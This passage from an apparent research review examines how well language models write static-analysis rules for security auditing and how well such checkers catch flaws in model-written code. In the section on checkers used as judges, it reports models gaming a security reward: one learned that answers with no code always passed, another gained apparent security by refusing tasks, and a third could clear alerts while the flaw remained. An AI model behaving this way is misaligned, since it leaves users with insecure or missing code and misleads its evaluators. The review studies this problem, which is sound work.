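The improvement was smaller across 39 rules from kernel fixes. SemWeaver's improved rules raised an alert on 23 of the flawed versions, compared with 15 after KNighter's own revisions. The other 16 improved rules missed the flaws they came from.

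A fix can also add a check far from the dangerous operation. Wu and colleagues warn that translating such a change directly can produce a rule that detects the fix instead of the flaw. They generalise only when several cases support the same pattern. Their rule for command injection in Python, for example, draws on 13 CVEs from different projects. This safeguard is sensible, but it again requires several examples.

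### Rules about library functions

Another way to generalise from a single fix is to identify the library function the developers had used unsafely. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-Guided Vulnerability Detection*, do this for Java with their system, VulGenie. One example is a flaw in GeoTools, a library for geographic data. GeoTools passed users' expressions to another library, JXPath. JXPath could run Java methods named in those expressions, so an attacker could run code on the server.

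The fix changed 263 lines, but only one contained the essential defence, which gave JXPath an empty list of functions that expressions could call. VulGenie derives a rule from the fix in three steps:

1. It divides the fix into small changes and groups those that depend on each other, which separates the security changes from the rest.
2. It traces the unprotected data forward through the old version and the new defence backward through the library's source code. A function where the two traces meet is one that needs the defence.
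3. A model describes when that function is dangerous and what makes it safe, and fills in a structured rule.

The second step can find dangerous functions that don't appear in the fix, such as `selectSingleNode` in JXPath. This matters because only 23.2% of the functions that need protection appear directly in the changed lines. The finished rule describes JXPath, so it applies to any program that uses the library. Chen and colleagues used it to find two previously unknown vulnerabilities in another application, Convertigo.

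VulGenie produced 242 rules from 150 fixes, and 198 of them were correct, a precision of 81.82%. CodeQL lacked 177 of the correct rules. For 29 of the 44 wrong rules, VulGenie had failed to obtain a library's source code, and the errors disappeared when Chen and colleagues supplied it. When they replaced the grouping in the first step with the model's own selection of security changes, only 33 rules were correct and 65 were wrong.

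Chen and colleagues then scanned ten popular Java applications. VulGenie raised 55 alerts, of which 9 were false alarms and 46 were previously unknown vulnerabilities that developers confirmed. CodeQL found 18 of the 46 and raised 114 false alarms. VulGenie's reported recall of 100% means little, because the list of real flaws included only those found by at least one of the three tools compared. But the 46 new vulnerabilities are strong evidence that rules from individual fixes can work in other projects, as long as the rules describe a shared library.

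The scan is not fully repeatable, because it also uses a model. VulGenie first looks for the exact defences listed in a rule. If it finds none, a model judges whether other code has the same effect. An auditor could skip the second step and get repeatable alerts, but a program whose defence was a differently named function would then trigger a false alarm.

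## Reviewing a rule before relying on it

A person can read a rule before anyone runs it, which nobody can do with a model's verdict. Much of the case for auditing with rules rests on this advantage, and the argument has four premises:

1. The rule exists in writing and determines every alert.
2. A person can read it.
3. Reading it reveals its errors.
4. The checker does what the reader thinks the rule says.

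If all four hold, an auditor can correct a rule's errors before relying on it.

The first premise holds for a Joern or CodeQL query that runs on its own. It fails when a model determines the final result, as in KNighter, where a model filters the alerts. Whether the second holds depends on the rule and the reader. A Python programmer can read the Semgrep version of the invoice rule, but few people could work through all of QLPro's queries for one project.

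The fourth premise can fail because the checker applies the rule to its own graph of the program. MoCQ's models and human experts wrongly assumed that Joern linked JavaScript function references to their definitions. A reviewer who assumed the same would have approved queries that relied on those links.

The third premise is the weakest, and a few small changes to the invoice rule show why.

### Three faulty rules that run

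The Joern version of the rule finds its sink with `cpg.call.name("execute").argument(1)`. Joern would accept each of these faulty versions without an error:

- **Fixed name.** The sink is `cpg.call.name("execute").argument(1).codeExact("sql")`, which matches only if the argument is a variable called `sql`.
- **Wrong sink name.** The sink is `cpg.call.name("cursor.execute").argument(1)`. This is how the call looks in the source code, but Joern stores its name as `execute`, so the rule finds no sinks.
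- **Any call cleans.** The sink is correct, but the rule drops every path on which the value passes through another function after `request.args.get` returns it. In effect, every function counts as a sanitizer.

The last version still catches the flaw in the original handler, where the value goes straight into the SQL text. But the rule would miss the flaw if a programmer added `.strip()` to the end of line 4. The injection would still work, because `.strip()` only removes spaces and line breaks from the ends of the text.

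The table shows each version's results on four tests. The held-out project here contains a known injection in which the input goes through `.strip()`.

| Test | Correct result | Fixed name | Wrong sink name | Any call cleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw: the original handler | alert | alert | **no alert** | alert |
| Renamed copy: `sql` becomes `query` | alert | **no alert** | **no alert** | alert |
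| Fixed copy: the parameterised query | no alert | no alert | no alert | no alert |
| Held-out project | alert | depends on the variable's name | **no alert** | **no alert** |

Running the rule on the known flaw exposes the wrong sink name immediately, and MoCQ's feedback loop would catch it automatically. A reader could easily miss it, because the faulty line looks more like the source code than the correct line does. The hard-coded variable name is easier to spot by reading, and running the rule on the renamed copy confirms it. A held-out project is a less reliable test for this second fault, because many programmers call such a variable `sql`.

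A rule with the third fault passes every test on the handler, including QLCoder's paired test of the flawed and fixed versions. A careful reader might catch the fault by asking which functions actually make the input safe. Otherwise, catching it requires running the rule on a held-out project that contains the kind of flaw it misses. The project's flaws have to be known in advance so that a reviewer can tell whether a rule that reports nothing has missed one.

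Running the rule on the fixed copy reveals none of the three faults, because they all remove alerts. It does reveal faults that add false alerts, such as treating every argument of `execute` as a sink.

Careful reading and simple tests can both miss an error that depends on a plausible assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes an Android driver in which a negative number from the user could turn into a positive limit and cause an overflow. A check near the dangerous code made it look safe, and both a model and a manual review overlooked the flaw. A model can write the same assumption into a harness, the small program that sets up the code for analysis. If the harness restricts the user's number to safe values, the analyser will correctly find no bug in what it was given. A rule can hide a bug in the same way if it lists a faulty cleaning function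 as a sanitizer.

### What experts found in LLMxCPG's queries

*LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between a query that runs and a query that fits the flaw. The system uses two fine-tuned models. The first writes Joern queries for C or C++ code without any information about whether the code has a flaw or what the flaw is. Joern runs the queries and cuts the code down to the lines around the paths it finds. The second model then classifies those lines as vulnerable or safe.

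To train the query writer, they had DeepSeek-v3 write queries and ran them on Joern. DeepSeek got up to two more attempts after an error, and only valid queries went into the training data. On 1,278 test samples, the models then produced this many valid queries:

| Model | Valid queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, before fine-tuning | 19 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 132 | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, after fine-tuning | 1,278 | 100% |

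One of DeepSeek's typical mistakes is similar to the wrong sink name above. To find calls to `print`, it wrote `cpg.call.code("print")`, which returns nothing because `code` holds the whole call, including its arguments. The correct property is `name`.

Lekssays and colleagues then chose 50 queries from the fine-tuned model, 25 from cases the classifier got right and 25 from cases it got wrong. Three security experts read the queries and judged whether each one matched the flaw and isolated it with little irrelevant code.

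| Experts' judgement | Verdict right (25) | Verdict wrong (25) |
|---|---|---|
| The query fitted the flaw | 19 (76%) | 7 (28%) |
| The query targeted another kind of weakness | no breakdown | 10 (40%) |
| Right kind of weakness, but important context missing | no breakdown | 8 (32%) |

The ten queries that looked for the wrong weakness are therefore 40% of the cases the classifier got wrong, not 40% of all the system's queries. The sample came from two datasets, on which the classifier was right 60% and 73% of the time. Weighting the two columns by those rates suggests that about 57% to 63% of the queries fitted the flaw, although every query in the test was valid. This is only a rough estimate because there were so few queries.

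The audit partly supports the third premise, because the experts found errors that Joern had accepted. But they were reading queries for code whose flaws were already documented, while a reviewer of a general rule has to imagine the programs it might miss. The experts also disagreed on some queries. Their Fleiss' kappa on the first 25 was 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and they settled the differences by discussion.

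In LLMxCPG, a learned model gives the final verdict, so the system lacks the property that makes rules attractive. The query did not fit the flaw in 6 of the 25 cases with a correct verdict, so a correct verdict does not prove that the query is correct. The classifier's threshold for labelling code vulnerable also varied from 0.19 to 0.59 between datasets, and Lekssays and colleagues set it using 20 labelled examples for each dataset.

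They also ran a version of the renaming test, giving function parameters random names. This cut the classifier's recall from 95% to 70% on one of three datasets, while on the other two recall hardly changed or rose slightly. If a rule depends on a name, a reviewer can find the name and delete it, which isn't possible with the classifier.

### Errors that remain after a person has read every rule

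*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026), a study outside security, shows what careful review can miss. Ghimire and Damian collected instructions that developers write for coding agents, such as "never import from `src/server/` in `src/client/`". Claude Opus 5.5 picked out the rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts, and rewrote each one as a structured rule listing the folders covered, the exceptions and the forbidden imports. Ghimire compared every structured rule with the original sentence and the project, and corrected or rejected it where necessary. An ordinary program then checked the code against the 184 remaining rules.

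The program reported that 51 rules were already broken on the day the developers wrote them. Ghimire and Damian examined all 51 and confirmed 33. In 15 of the others, the structured form did not match the sentence or left out an exception, even though Ghimire had reviewed it. In two more, the program had matched an import to the wrong part of the code.

Errors were much rarer among the 129 rules that the program reported as intact. In a sample of 80, only two had a structured form that did not fully express the sentence. This is partly a selection effect, because a mistranslated rule often raises a false alarm and ends up among the alerts. Investigating alerts is therefore an efficient way to find rules that are too broad, but it won't find rules that are too narrow.

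Ghimire and Damian also searched the code behind 40 of the 129 rules that the program reported as intact, and found that five had violations the program missed. At that rate, about 16 of the 129 would be broken. They attribute the misses to imports that the program could not trace, for example because Java packages don't always match folders. A reviewer could understand those rules correctly and still miss the problem, which lies in the fourth premise.

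A second reviewer accepted 34 of 40 structured rules. Five of the six disagreements arose because the review sheet left out part of the rule. In four of those cases, the sheet didn't show that the rule applied to each folder in a group separately, which allowed a module to import its own files. The equivalent mistake for the invoice rule would be to show a reviewer the three-line query without the declaration of how data moves through `execute`. The sixth rule had a real gap because it captured only part of its sentence.

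The second reviewer could see Ghimire's judgement and the model's reasons. Ghimire and Damian warn that reviewers may favour an answer they have already read. An auditor who reads the model's explanation of a rule before the rule itself could be biased in the same way.

### When one model writes both the code and the rule

Suppose a model mistakes the shop's faulty `clean_id` function for one that makes input safe. When it writes code, it will call `clean_id` before building the SQL command. If it also writes the rules, it may list `clean_id` as a sanitizer, and the checker will then pass the flaw every time. *The End of Code Review* (2026) raises this concern about models that review code written by models of the same family, but offers no measurements.

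There is little direct evidence from security. None of the experiments described here compares, on the same code, rules written by the model that generated the code with rules written by another model.

The closest study is *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). One model wrote code for 280 security-related tasks, and four reviewers, usually copies of the same model, scored it and suggested improvements over five rounds. CodeQL then checked the results. Review cut the overall rate of vulnerabilities by up to half. But among programs the reviewers rated ready to use, some kinds of flaw became more common from round to round. These included log injection, which lets a user forge log entries, and redirects to an address the user controls. The same kinds of flaw recurred across different models, and using one model to write and another to review did not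 solve the problem.

This is good evidence that different models overlook similar flaws, but it is not entirely direct. A program counted as ready if its average score was at least 3 out of 5, and only one of the four reviewers was responsible for security. If that reviewer noticed a flaw and gave a 1 while the others gave 4s, the average would be 3.25 and the program would still count as ready. The reviewers also judged code directly rather than writing rules.

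In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked five models to review the security of 89 programs that the models had written themselves, each with a flaw that a solver had proved possible. The models identified 70 of the programs (79%) as vulnerable, so a model may detect a flaw in review that it failed to avoid when writing. But every program was vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. The study also did not test whether a different model would have caught the other 19. Blain and Noiseux run a company whose analysis tool they used in the study.

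Other security studies have mixed results. In *QuiLL* (2025), different models detected largely the same CVEs, and no model could explain certain others. Some of that overlap could be because certain flaws are easier to find. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), models searching logs for signs of an attack rarely raised the same false alarms. However, that study did not analyse missed attacks, which are the errors that matter for a blind spot.

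Evidence from outside security is stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

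In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A vague description of a flaw could likewise lead two rule writers to the same mistake. A majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

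A second model may therefore help even if it isn't independent. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 43%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer.

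Researchers could test this concern directly by having models A and B each write programs and rules for the same kinds of flaw, then running both sets of rules on both sets of programs. If A's rules missed more flaws in A's programs and B's rules missed more in B's, that would be clear evidence that a model tends to miss the same flaws when writing rules as when writing programs. If both sets of rules missed the same flaws in all the programs, having a different model write the rules would not help.

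Until someone runs such a test, using a different model to write the rules is an easy precaution, but examples from outside either model are probably better. Known CVEs and a library's documentation do not depend on the code writer's assumptions. The rule writer should also be cautious about using the audited code as a guide to what is safe. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models shown faulty code wrote more tests that accepted the fault, and fewer that exposed it, than models shown the corrected code. A rule writer may need to read the code to find `clean_id`, but a test with hostile input should determine whether the function counts as a sanitizer.

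### A review checklist

The quick tests come first, so that nobody spends an hour reading a rule that cannot find its own example.

1. **State the purpose.** Before looking at the rule or the model's explanation, write one sentence about what it should catch, with one example it should flag and one it should leave alone.
2. **Run it on a known flaw.** If there is no alert, print the sources and sinks separately. An empty list usually points to a wrong name.
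3. **Run it on the fixed copy.** An alert on the repaired lines means that the rule is too broad or that the checker needs a better description of a library function.
4. **Change the example without removing the flaw.** Rename the variables and functions, add a harmless call such as `.strip()`, and move part of the code into another function. The alert should remain each time.
5. **Read the complete rule.** Include the labels, exceptions, data-flow declarations and settings. For each name, ask whether it belongs to a library or only to the example. For each sanitizer, try to write an input that gets past it.
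6. **Run it on held-out projects with known flaws.** Count the misses as well as the false alarms, and trace each miss to the rule or to the checker's graph.
7. **Get a second reading.** Give the reviewer the whole rule and the test results, but not the first reviewer's verdict.
8. **Save the tests with the rule.** Record its known gaps and the checker's version, and repeat the tests whenever the rule or the checker changes.

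## What existing rules catch in code written by models

A rule that has passed review may perform differently on model-written code than on the projects used to test it. Most of the evidence on model-written code concerns rules that people wrote, such as those that come with CodeQL and Semgrep. To measure these rules' recall, someone must determine which programs are flawed without relying on the checker, and few studies do this. Firouzi and Ghafari examined nine code generation studies published at leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight scored the code with static analysers, and four of those included no manual inspection.

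### Two checkers against human reviewers

Firouzi and Ghafari's own comparison, mentioned in the first section, used 1,080 Python samples, ten for each of 108 tasks. GPT-4o wrote the samples, criticising and revising its code as it went. Each task is prone to one kind of flaw. One reviewer checked every sample for that flaw, and a second independently checked one sample per task. They agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.94).

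Firouzi and Ghafari give the recall and precision of each checker, and of the alerts on which both agreed. Those percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | CodeQL | Semgrep | Flagged by both | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed samples flagged, of 421 | 143 | 227 | 126 | 244 |
| Secure samples flagged, of 659 | 70 | 210 | 40 | 240 |
| Recall | 34% | 54% | 30% | 58% |
| Precision | 67% | 52% | 76% | 50% |
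| Verdicts that match the reviewers | 68% | 63% | 69% | 61% |
| Secure share of the samples that pass | 68% | 70% | 68% | 70% |

Adding CodeQL to Semgrep catches only about 17 more flawed samples and raises about 30 more false alarms. Both checkers miss 177 of the 421 flawed samples, or 42%.

The paper's text gives different agreement rates, 61% for CodeQL and 65% for Semgrep. The recall and precision are probably correct, because they also reproduce the share of samples that each checker passed (80% and 60%). If so, a pass from Semgrep raises the chance that a sample is secure from 61% to 70%, and a pass from CodeQL raises it to 68%. The first section's estimates of 72% and 64% used the published agreement rates.

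Agreement with the reviewers is a poor measure of a checker. Calling every sample secure would match the reviewers 61% of the time but find no flawed samples. Acting on every alert from either checker would also match them 61% of the time, but would find 244 flawed samples.

The overall share of code rated secure can also be misleading. Semgrep rated 60% of the samples secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, but only because its errors nearly cancelled out. It missed about 194 flawed samples and flagged about 210 secure ones.

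One of the missed flaws was in code that was supposed to redirect users only to pages on `example.com`. The code checked each address against a text pattern, but one such as `example.com@evil.com` may pass. A browser treats the part before the `@` as a user name and opens `evil.com`. Neither checker raised an alert, and GPT-4o often presented this code as secure.

The reviewers looked for only one kind of flaw in each sample. If a checker found a real flaw of another kind, the comparison could count it as a false alarm, so the true precision may be higher. Ten answers to the same task are also likely to resemble each other, so the 1,080 samples provide less evidence than 1,080 independent ones would.

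### Rules written for AI-generated Python

*DeVAIC* (Cotroneo, De Luca and Liguori, 2024) describes an early set of hand-written rules designed specifically for generated code, unlike the standard rules in CodeQL and Semgrep. Cotroneo and colleagues took 240 flawed Python snippets from two public collections and grouped them by type of flaw. They replaced the variable names with placeholders to make similar snippets easier to match, then used an algorithm to extract the longest sequence of text that two snippets had in common. They turned these shared patterns into 85 rules for 35 kinds of flaw.

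The rules are regular expressions, which search text without building a graph. One matches a call to `request.args.get` whose result is assigned to a variable, followed by a function call with that variable as an argument. As described, it would miss the invoice handler, because line 7 adds the value to a string instead of passing it to a function. SQL injection is not among the 35 kinds of flaw.

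Text searches have the advantage of working on code fragments. In 65 of the 500 snippets in this study, models returned a function without the `import` lines it needed. One fragment used `yaml.load`, which can run commands hidden in the data it reads. CodeQL and Bandit raised no alert because the import was missing, and Semgrep also missed the flaw. A rule that searches for the text `yaml.load` finds it.

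For the main test, Cotroneo and colleagues gave 125 prompts to each of four tools: ChatGPT, Google Gemini, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Copilot. Three reviewers judged 271 of the 500 snippets flawed. The researchers added the missing imports before running the other checkers. The table shows their results beside those of Firouzi and Ghafari.

| Checker | Recall, 500 snippets | Precision, 500 snippets | Recall, 1,080 samples | Precision, 1,080 samples |
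|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVAIC | 92% | 97% | – | – |
| Bandit | 62% | 84% | – | – |
| Semgrep | 58% | 91% | 54% | 52% |
| CodeQL | 39% | 85% | 34% | 67% |

The recall of Semgrep and CodeQL is similar across the two studies, which is somewhat reassuring, but the studies took many of their prompts from the same two benchmarks, SecurityEval and LLMSecEval. Recall can be far lower on other tasks. Lunghi and colleagues measured 4% to 6% on one set. The difference in precision has at least two likely causes. More of the 500 snippets were flawed (54%, compared with 39%), and the reviewers counted any kind of flaw.

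DeVAIC reached 92% recall, but its test was not fully separate from the material used to develop its rules. The rules are based on SecurityEval and on a set of scenarios designed to test GitHub Copilot. Of the 125 test prompts, 100 came from SecurityEval and LLMSecEval, and LLMSecEval is a rewritten version of those Copilot scenarios, as Morkonda, Selim and Assal explain in *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026). The tested code was new, but the rules were probably developed from many of the same tasks.

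The snippets were also very short, averaging 54 tokens (words and symbols). DeVAIC slows down sharply on longer code. It took 0.12 seconds to scan 73 tokens and 75 seconds to scan 6,892, and a typical application is much longer than that.

### Attacking the programs that passed

Instead of asking reviewers to read the code, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, attacked programs that had passed. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python samples from three security collections. The checkers flagged 701 samples and raised no alert on the other 654, which then went through two further stages:

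1. An agent based on GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, read each sample five times and listed possible flaws. Pourleyli and colleagues kept those that appeared in at least three readings, which left 394 suspected flaws in 235 samples.
2. A second agent, based on the same model, wrote attack programs and ran them against the code in an isolated container. It made five attempts at each suspected flaw, and at least three had to succeed for the flaw to count as confirmed.

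The second agent confirmed 120 flaws in 83 of the 654 samples (12.7%). Including cases with only partial evidence raises the number of flawed samples to 95 (14.5%). The static checkers took 77 seconds to check the whole collection, while the two agents took almost 29 hours.

These percentages don't estimate the checkers' recall, because nobody established how many of the 701 flagged samples were flawed. They also don't show how many flaws were left among the 654. The second agent attacked only what the first had suspected, without network access or outside services. It could not trigger another 208 suspected flaws under those conditions, so the code may still be unsafe.

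Most of the confirmed flaws were not in code known to come from a model:

| Collection | Samples | Suspected flaws | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode, risky scenarios for testing coding agents | 810 | 315 | 106 |
| CyberNative, vulnerable code generated by models | 424 | 42 | 12 |
| SecurityEval, security-related programming tasks | 121 | 37 | 2 |

Only 12 of the 120 came from the collection that Pourleyli and colleagues describe as model-generated, and that collection is intentionally vulnerable. The result shows that generated code can pass two checkers and still be open to attack, but the rate of one in seven is weak evidence about ordinary generated code.

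At least 42 of the 120 confirmed flaws belonged to classes that neither checker reported anywhere in the 1,355 samples:

| Class | What goes wrong | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-338 | the program uses a predictable random number generator for security | 15 |
| CWE-916 | the program stores passwords with a hash that is too quick to compute | 9 |
| CWE-73 | a user controls a file name or path | 6 |
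| CWE-770 | the program sets no limit on the resources it allocates | 6 |
| CWE-862 | the program does not check whether the user has permission | 6 |

Some of this gap may be due to labelling, because Bandit reported CWE-330 (insufficiently random values) in other samples, and CWE-338 is a narrower form of it. But a missing permission check, like the one in the invoice handler, is hard to express as a pattern.

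The weakest part of the method is that the same model proposed the flaws, tested them and judged whether its own attacks had worked. No human expert checked the verdicts. The agent confirmed all 29 suspected cases of CWE-338 and CWE-330, but Pourleyli and colleagues note that such a test may only show that the random number generator is predictable, which both agents could already see in the code. A successful attack on a path traversal is more convincing, because the attack program has to read a file it should not be able to reach. The agent confirmed 7 of 35 suspected path traversals.

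### How far checkers disagree

In Firouzi and Ghafari's comparison, the two checkers together flagged about 484 samples, but both flagged only about 166 of them (34%). An auditor who switched checkers would therefore get a very different list of suspicious samples from the same code.

Checkers can also disagree on whether a change to the prompt makes code safer. Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, had ten models write C and C++ programs for 84 tasks. Each model did this twice, once as a general assistant and once with an instruction to write secure code. Three checkers scanned the results, and Shahid and colleagues counted how many different CWEs each one reported:

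| Checker | General assistant | Instructed to write secure code |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 37 | 29 |
| Snyk Code | 10 | 12 |
| CodeShield | 3 | 2 |

The instruction reduced the variety of flaws that CodeQL found but slightly increased the variety that Snyk Code found. CodeQL reported the most classes of flaw even though it could analyse only the files that compiled.

Much of the difference comes from what the checkers cover. CodeShield had 23 rules for C and C++, while CodeQL ran an extended set of queries. The labels also exaggerate the gap. CodeQL's counts for four CWEs related to file paths are identical for every model, probably because one query is labeled with all four. The number of weaknesses found in generated code therefore means little without the names of the checker and its rules. The table also does not show which alerts were correct, and the models were old and mostly small.

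### When the checker is also the judge

If a study defines "insecure" as "flagged by the checker", the checker cannot miss a flaw or raise a false alarm. Its errors go straight into the reported rate of insecurity. Let p be the true share of flawed programs, r the checker's recall and f the share of secure programs that it wrongly flags. The study will report

```
q = r × p + f × (1 − p)
```

In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, 39% of the code samples are vulnerable. CodeQL flags 34% of the vulnerable samples and about 11% of the safe ones. At those rates it would flag 20% of all samples, about half the true rate of vulnerable code.

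A comparison between models can be wrong even if it uses the same checker for all of them, because the checker's recall may depend on which model wrote the code. In the test by Cotroneo and colleagues, CodeQL's recall was 54% on ChatGPT's code and 26% on GitHub Copilot's. The published scores imply that the reviewers judged about 55% of the snippets from each tool flawed. CodeQL flagged about a third of ChatGPT's snippets and only about 15% of Copilot's, so its results alone would have made ChatGPT's code look more than twice as insecure as Copilot's.

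The same problem could affect comparisons between people and models. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) uses Semgrep to compare the security of human-written and AI-generated code. If Semgrep detects more of the flaws that one group tends to make, that group will appear to write less secure code.

The most widely publicised figures come from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter But Not Safer* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56% for more than 100 models over four rounds of testing. In 2025, the failure rate was 45%, and Veracode said it had judged the code with its own product, Veracode Static Analysis. It has used the same test framework since then, according to its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). The test has 80 tasks, which cover four programming languages and four kinds of flaw and include no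 instruction to write secure code.

The true rate could be quite different from the reported one. Solving the formula for p gives

```
p = (q − f) / (r − f)
```

The reported failure rate was 44%. If the scanner had the error rates Semgrep had in Firouzi and Ghafari's data, where it caught 54% of flawed programs and wrongly flagged 32% of secure ones, then 55% of the programs would be flawed. If it caught 90% of flawed programs and wrongly flagged 5% of secure ones, 46% would be flawed. The failure rate alone does not show which estimate is closer to the true share.

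Veracode's more interesting claim is that the security of model-written code has stopped improving. A fixed set of tasks and a fixed scanner are good for measuring a trend if the scanner's error rates stay the same, but they may not. If newer models write defences that the scanner does not recognise, as CodeQL failed to recognise `allowed_file`, the scanner will miss some real improvement. Models passed only 15% of the cross-site scripting tests, according to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), so those tests would be a good place to check for this. An independent review of a few dozen of the failures would show whether the code or the scanner was at fault.

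Pass rates also varied widely between models. In the summer 2026 round, GPT-5.5 passed 68% of the tests, while six of the eleven new models each passed between 50% and 53%, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026).

Totals that count alerts depend even more on what the checker looks for. Morkonda and colleagues report 995 vulnerabilities in 567 Python programs from seven AI tools. Of these, 559 were CodeQL alerts, and about 260 of those alerts concerned Flask's debug mode, which can let an attacker run code if the developer leaves it on. CodeQL found no instances of six of the study's 12 kinds of flaw, including SQL injection, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to search for those six. It reported 436 more flaws, including 51 SQL injections. The researchers removed duplicates by hand but do not say how many of the remaining findings were false.

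Flawed code is more likely to pass a checker when the model can learn what the checker accepts. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) uses CodeQL and Bandit to measure the security of programs before and after a model repairs them. In one version of the experiment, the model also sees the alerts from both checkers. It can then improve the score by removing whatever triggered an alert, even if the flaw remains.

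Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, used a checker as part of the reward in training. Their model got a reward when CodeGuru, Amazon's checker, found nothing wrong with its code. Early on, it learned that an answer with no code always counted as secure, so the researchers reserved the full reward for secure answers that contained code. The 14-billion-parameter version of the model improved very unevenly:

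| Benchmark | How it judges the code | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 98.4% |
| CWEval | CodeQL and tests that run the code | 48.0% | 52.0% |

The model's 98.4% score came from a different checker than the one it had trained against, so it did not simply learn the quirks of CodeGuru. But the gain nearly vanished when the code also had to work. The benchmarks contain different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. The problem is clearer with SafeCoder, an older training method, which raised the same base model's score on CodeLMSec to 97.9% but lowered its score on CWEval to 20.0%. Liu and colleagues conclude that much of SafeCoder's apparent security came from refusing tasks.

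It can still be reasonable to use a checker as the judge, because it treats every program the same way and can check thousands of them. *A.S.E* (2025), a benchmark for generated code, criticises verdicts from people and language models as unreliable and hard to reproduce. But the human reviewers in the two comparisons above were quite consistent, with a kappa of 0.94 in one and disagreement on about 2% of snippets in the other. A study could therefore run a checker on all the code, have people review a random sample of both flagged and unflagged programs, and use the formula to correct the total.

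### Model-written rules on model-written code

Apart from a few uses of language models as judges, all these studies test rules that people wrote. The first section describes a direct test of model-written rules on model-written code, by Han and colleagues. A non-exhaustive search of preprints from June 2025 onward found no others. The closest match was QLPro, but Hu and colleagues ran its model-written queries on existing Java projects.

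The rules in Han and colleagues' experiment worked well only on tasks that the rule writer had seen. DeVAIC's high recall may also depend on familiar tasks, even though people wrote its rules. Neither result shows how well a model could do if asked to write general rules for generated code.

Researchers could run a better test on existing samples by splitting Firouzi and Ghafari's 108 tasks in half, with every kind of flaw represented in both halves. A model would write rules from the first half, and the checker would run them on the second. The split has to be by task because ten answers to one task may share the same mistake. The reviewers' verdicts would be the reference, and CodeQL and Semgrep would provide a baseline on the same samples. Their current recall is 34% and 54%, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

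## Why real flaws are missed

Better rules would catch some of the flaws that CodeQL and Semgrep miss, but a rule can match only what is in the checker's graph, and the graph can contain only what is in the code. Catching a missed flaw may therefore take a better rule, a better graph, or information that the code doesn't contain.

### The causes of MoCQ's 74 misses

Li and colleagues sorted the 74 test flaws that MoCQ's rules missed, out of 343, by cause:

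| Cause | Misses | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The rule lacked a source or a dangerous operation | 28 (38%) | better rule |
| The graph lost the data flow at a dynamic call | 15 (20%) | better graph |
| The graph had inaccurate type information | 31 (42%) | better graph |

Rewriting the rules could not have fixed 46 of the 74 misses (15 + 31), or 62%. Fixing the other 28 would have raised recall from 78% to 87%. The experts' rules ran on the same checker and caught 23 of the 74, which is consistent with a limit of 28.

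A variant of the invoice code shows how a rule can lack a source:

```python
job = billing_queue.receive()
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = " + job["invoice_id"])
```

If outside partners can put jobs on this queue, the text in a job is as untrusted as the text in a web request. The rule misses the flaw because it lists only `request.args` as a source, and adding `billing_queue.receive` fixes this. Li and colleagues tested this kind of fix on their 132 Java flaws. With IRIS's labels in place of CodeQL's own lists, MoCQ's CodeQL rules found 82 flaws instead of 55, but false alarms rose from 256 to 383.

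In the next variant, the user's request decides which function runs:

```python
show = getattr(invoices, "load_" + request.args["kind"])
show(request.args["invoice_id"])
```

If `kind` is `invoice`, the program calls `load_invoice`, which pastes the number into an SQL command. The rule lists the right source and sink, but the search stops at the call because the graph has no edge from there to `load_invoice`. A better front end could add an edge from the call to every function in `invoices` whose name starts with `load_`, but this would also add some paths that never occur.

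The rule writer can work around this by treating the parameters of `load_invoice` as sources. The rule would then raise an alert even if the function only ever received safe values. So the count of 46 holds only if the rule writer is unwilling to accept such alerts.

Type information matters in this PHP example:

```php
$pin = json_decode($body)->pin;
if ($pin == $user->pin) { log_in($user); }
```

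PHP's `==` converts values of different types before comparing them, so an attacker who sends the JSON value `true` instead of a PIN will match almost any stored PIN. If the code read the PIN from an ordinary web form, the value would arrive as text and the attack would fail. A checker that has no type for `$pin` can only flag both versions of the code or neither.

LChecker, a specialised checker with better type inference, found all six test flaws of this kind, while MoCQ's rules found four. But LChecker also raised 37 false alarms to MoCQ's 22, because it considers several possible types when it can't determine a single one. A better graph can therefore also lower precision, although six flaws are too few to estimate by how much.

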